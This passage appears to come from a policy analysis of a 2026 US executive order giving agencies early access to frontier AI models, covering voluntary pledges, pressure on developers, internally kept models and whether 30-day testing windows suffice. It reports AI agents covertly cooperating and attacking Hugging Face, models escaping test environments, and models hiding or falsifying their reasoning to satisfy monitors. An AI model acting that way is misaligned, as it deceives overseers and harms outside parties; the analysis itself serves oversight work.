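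The scores measure whether outsiders could confirm that a company had kept its promises, and for nearly half of the indicators they could not. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

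The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

*MIT Technology Review* reported similar results in an earlier check, on the first anniversary of the 2023 commitments. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting. No comparable audit of the commitments seems to have followed.

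Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in 2026 were in the study, and they averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments and was late in keeping a separate promise. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised to revise it within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the final version in August.

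That example was easy to judge because xAI had named a document and a date. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be similarly precise, set duties that suit each company's business, and require public proof, such as a report after six months. A report that also described each company's practices before it signed would help show whether the pledge had changed those practices. The Accord's first six months would end on March 29, 2027.

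### Can a developer refuse?

A voluntary review is compulsory in effect if a company that refuses it loses contracts, customers or official goodwill. The clearest evidence comes from before the framework was ready. On June 24, 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

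In July CNBC reported that officials were also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen partners themselves, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC's two sources disagreed. Two anonymous sources are limited evidence, although Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 preview makes their claim more plausible. Approving customers is a narrower power than licensing a model, but a bank that officials leave off the list still cannot use the model.

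The evidence since August is thinner and mixed. Nothing public suggests that officials forced Google to give them early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in December despite the NSA's reported request. On the other side, the SI Force warned in October about late incident reports, though no federal rule requires such reports.

The government has not so far used contracts to compel developers to take part in the framework. Neither its neutrality terms nor its proposed clause on lawful use makes early access under Executive Order 14409 a condition of sale. No developer is publicly known to have lost business for staying out. However, the government doesn't publish who takes part, and a company that feared reprisal would have a reason to keep quiet.

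Sacks was right that voluntary arrangements can come to feel mandatory, but the order was not the main cause. Officials could have sent Anthropic the export-control letter and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 even if Trump had never signed the order. Public criteria for partners, like those the federation proposes, would probably restrain officials more than no process would.

Settling the question would require a list of the developers that declined a request and a record of what then happened to their contracts, partner lists and any investigations of them. The Government Accountability Office could compile both for Congress and publish the totals without naming companies or revealing anything about their models.

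### Models that stay inside the company

The access period in Executive Order 14409 depends on a planned release, but the worst incidents of the summer happened without one. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running internally, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

In November, Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives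 would put profits first.

The sources are anonymous, and the report gives no number for the "many" employees. But the companies' own disclosures confirm that models have escaped from test environments. Unreleased models can also be far ahead of public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

If a company responds to such fears by keeping a model to itself, officials might never see the model that worries its developer most. Anthropic came close to conceding this weakness in a review that depends on release when it replied to Mills. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that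 new safety requirements could slow its releases, which does not address the concern about internal use.

The order's focus on cyber capabilities is easier to defend than its link to release. The incidents were mostly break-ins, and a model that could hack Hugging Face would probably do well on a hacking benchmark, so an earlier test might have identified it as dangerous. But such a test measures how well a model can hack when asked, not whether it will hack without being asked, which was the problem in the summer.

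To show how much a review tied to a model's release would miss, the developer of each frontier model could record when its staff first used the model, when officials first got access, when anyone outside the company did, and when any serious incidents occurred. If most incidents happened before officials had access, the review would come too late. The companies already have this information, and the government could ask for it under the voluntary framework.

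### Are 30 days long enough?

Developers and agencies seldom disclose how long testers had with a model, and the government has not published testing times for any model under the August framework. The best comparisons come from earlier models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some had less than a week with o3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5.

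| Model or scheme | Who tested it | Time before wider release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's staff and outside testers | About six months |
| o3 (2025) | METR | About three weeks |
| o3 (2025) | Some other testers | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | About four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | CAISI | Unknown in total; 13 days between the limited and public releases |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |

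Thirty days is about as long as developers have recently given testers in the better cases, and much less than they gave in 2023. The shorter period gives some reason for concern, because one person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. The American and British institutes that tested o1 in 2024 called their findings preliminary, partly because they had so little time.

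The time testers need depends on what they are looking for. Computers can run and score hacking exercises within days, so a month should be enough to decide whether a model passes a cyber threshold. Finding ways around a model's safeguards is slower, because there is no complete list of methods to try. Studying whether a model helps untrained people do dangerous biology takes longer still, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work.

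The Fable 5 episode gives a rough idea of how long a narrower review can take. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department took 18 days to review its concerns and lift the restrictions, which it did after Anthropic worked with the government. That review covered one known problem, and both sides were in a hurry. If testers spent three weeks of a 30-day window looking for unknown problems, the developer would have nine days to fix any they found and let the testers check the fixes.

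In Britain's tests, the May version of Mythos completed the simulated corporate attack twice as often as the April version. Reviewing only the April version, even over a longer window, would have missed that change. Repeating the tests on each major version would help more than lengthening the window.

The organisations that receive a model after the government does may also need more than a month. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, and the order sets no minimum time between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else. Officials could measure a model's abilities correctly within 30 days and still leave a hospital or power company too little time to repair its systems.

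The government could settle much of this by publishing a short record after each release, listing how many days its testers had, which planned tests they did not finish, and any serious problems that emerged later. If testers had planned to look for most of those problems, the testing period is too short. If most were problems nobody had thought to test for, a wider range of testers would probably help more than extra days.
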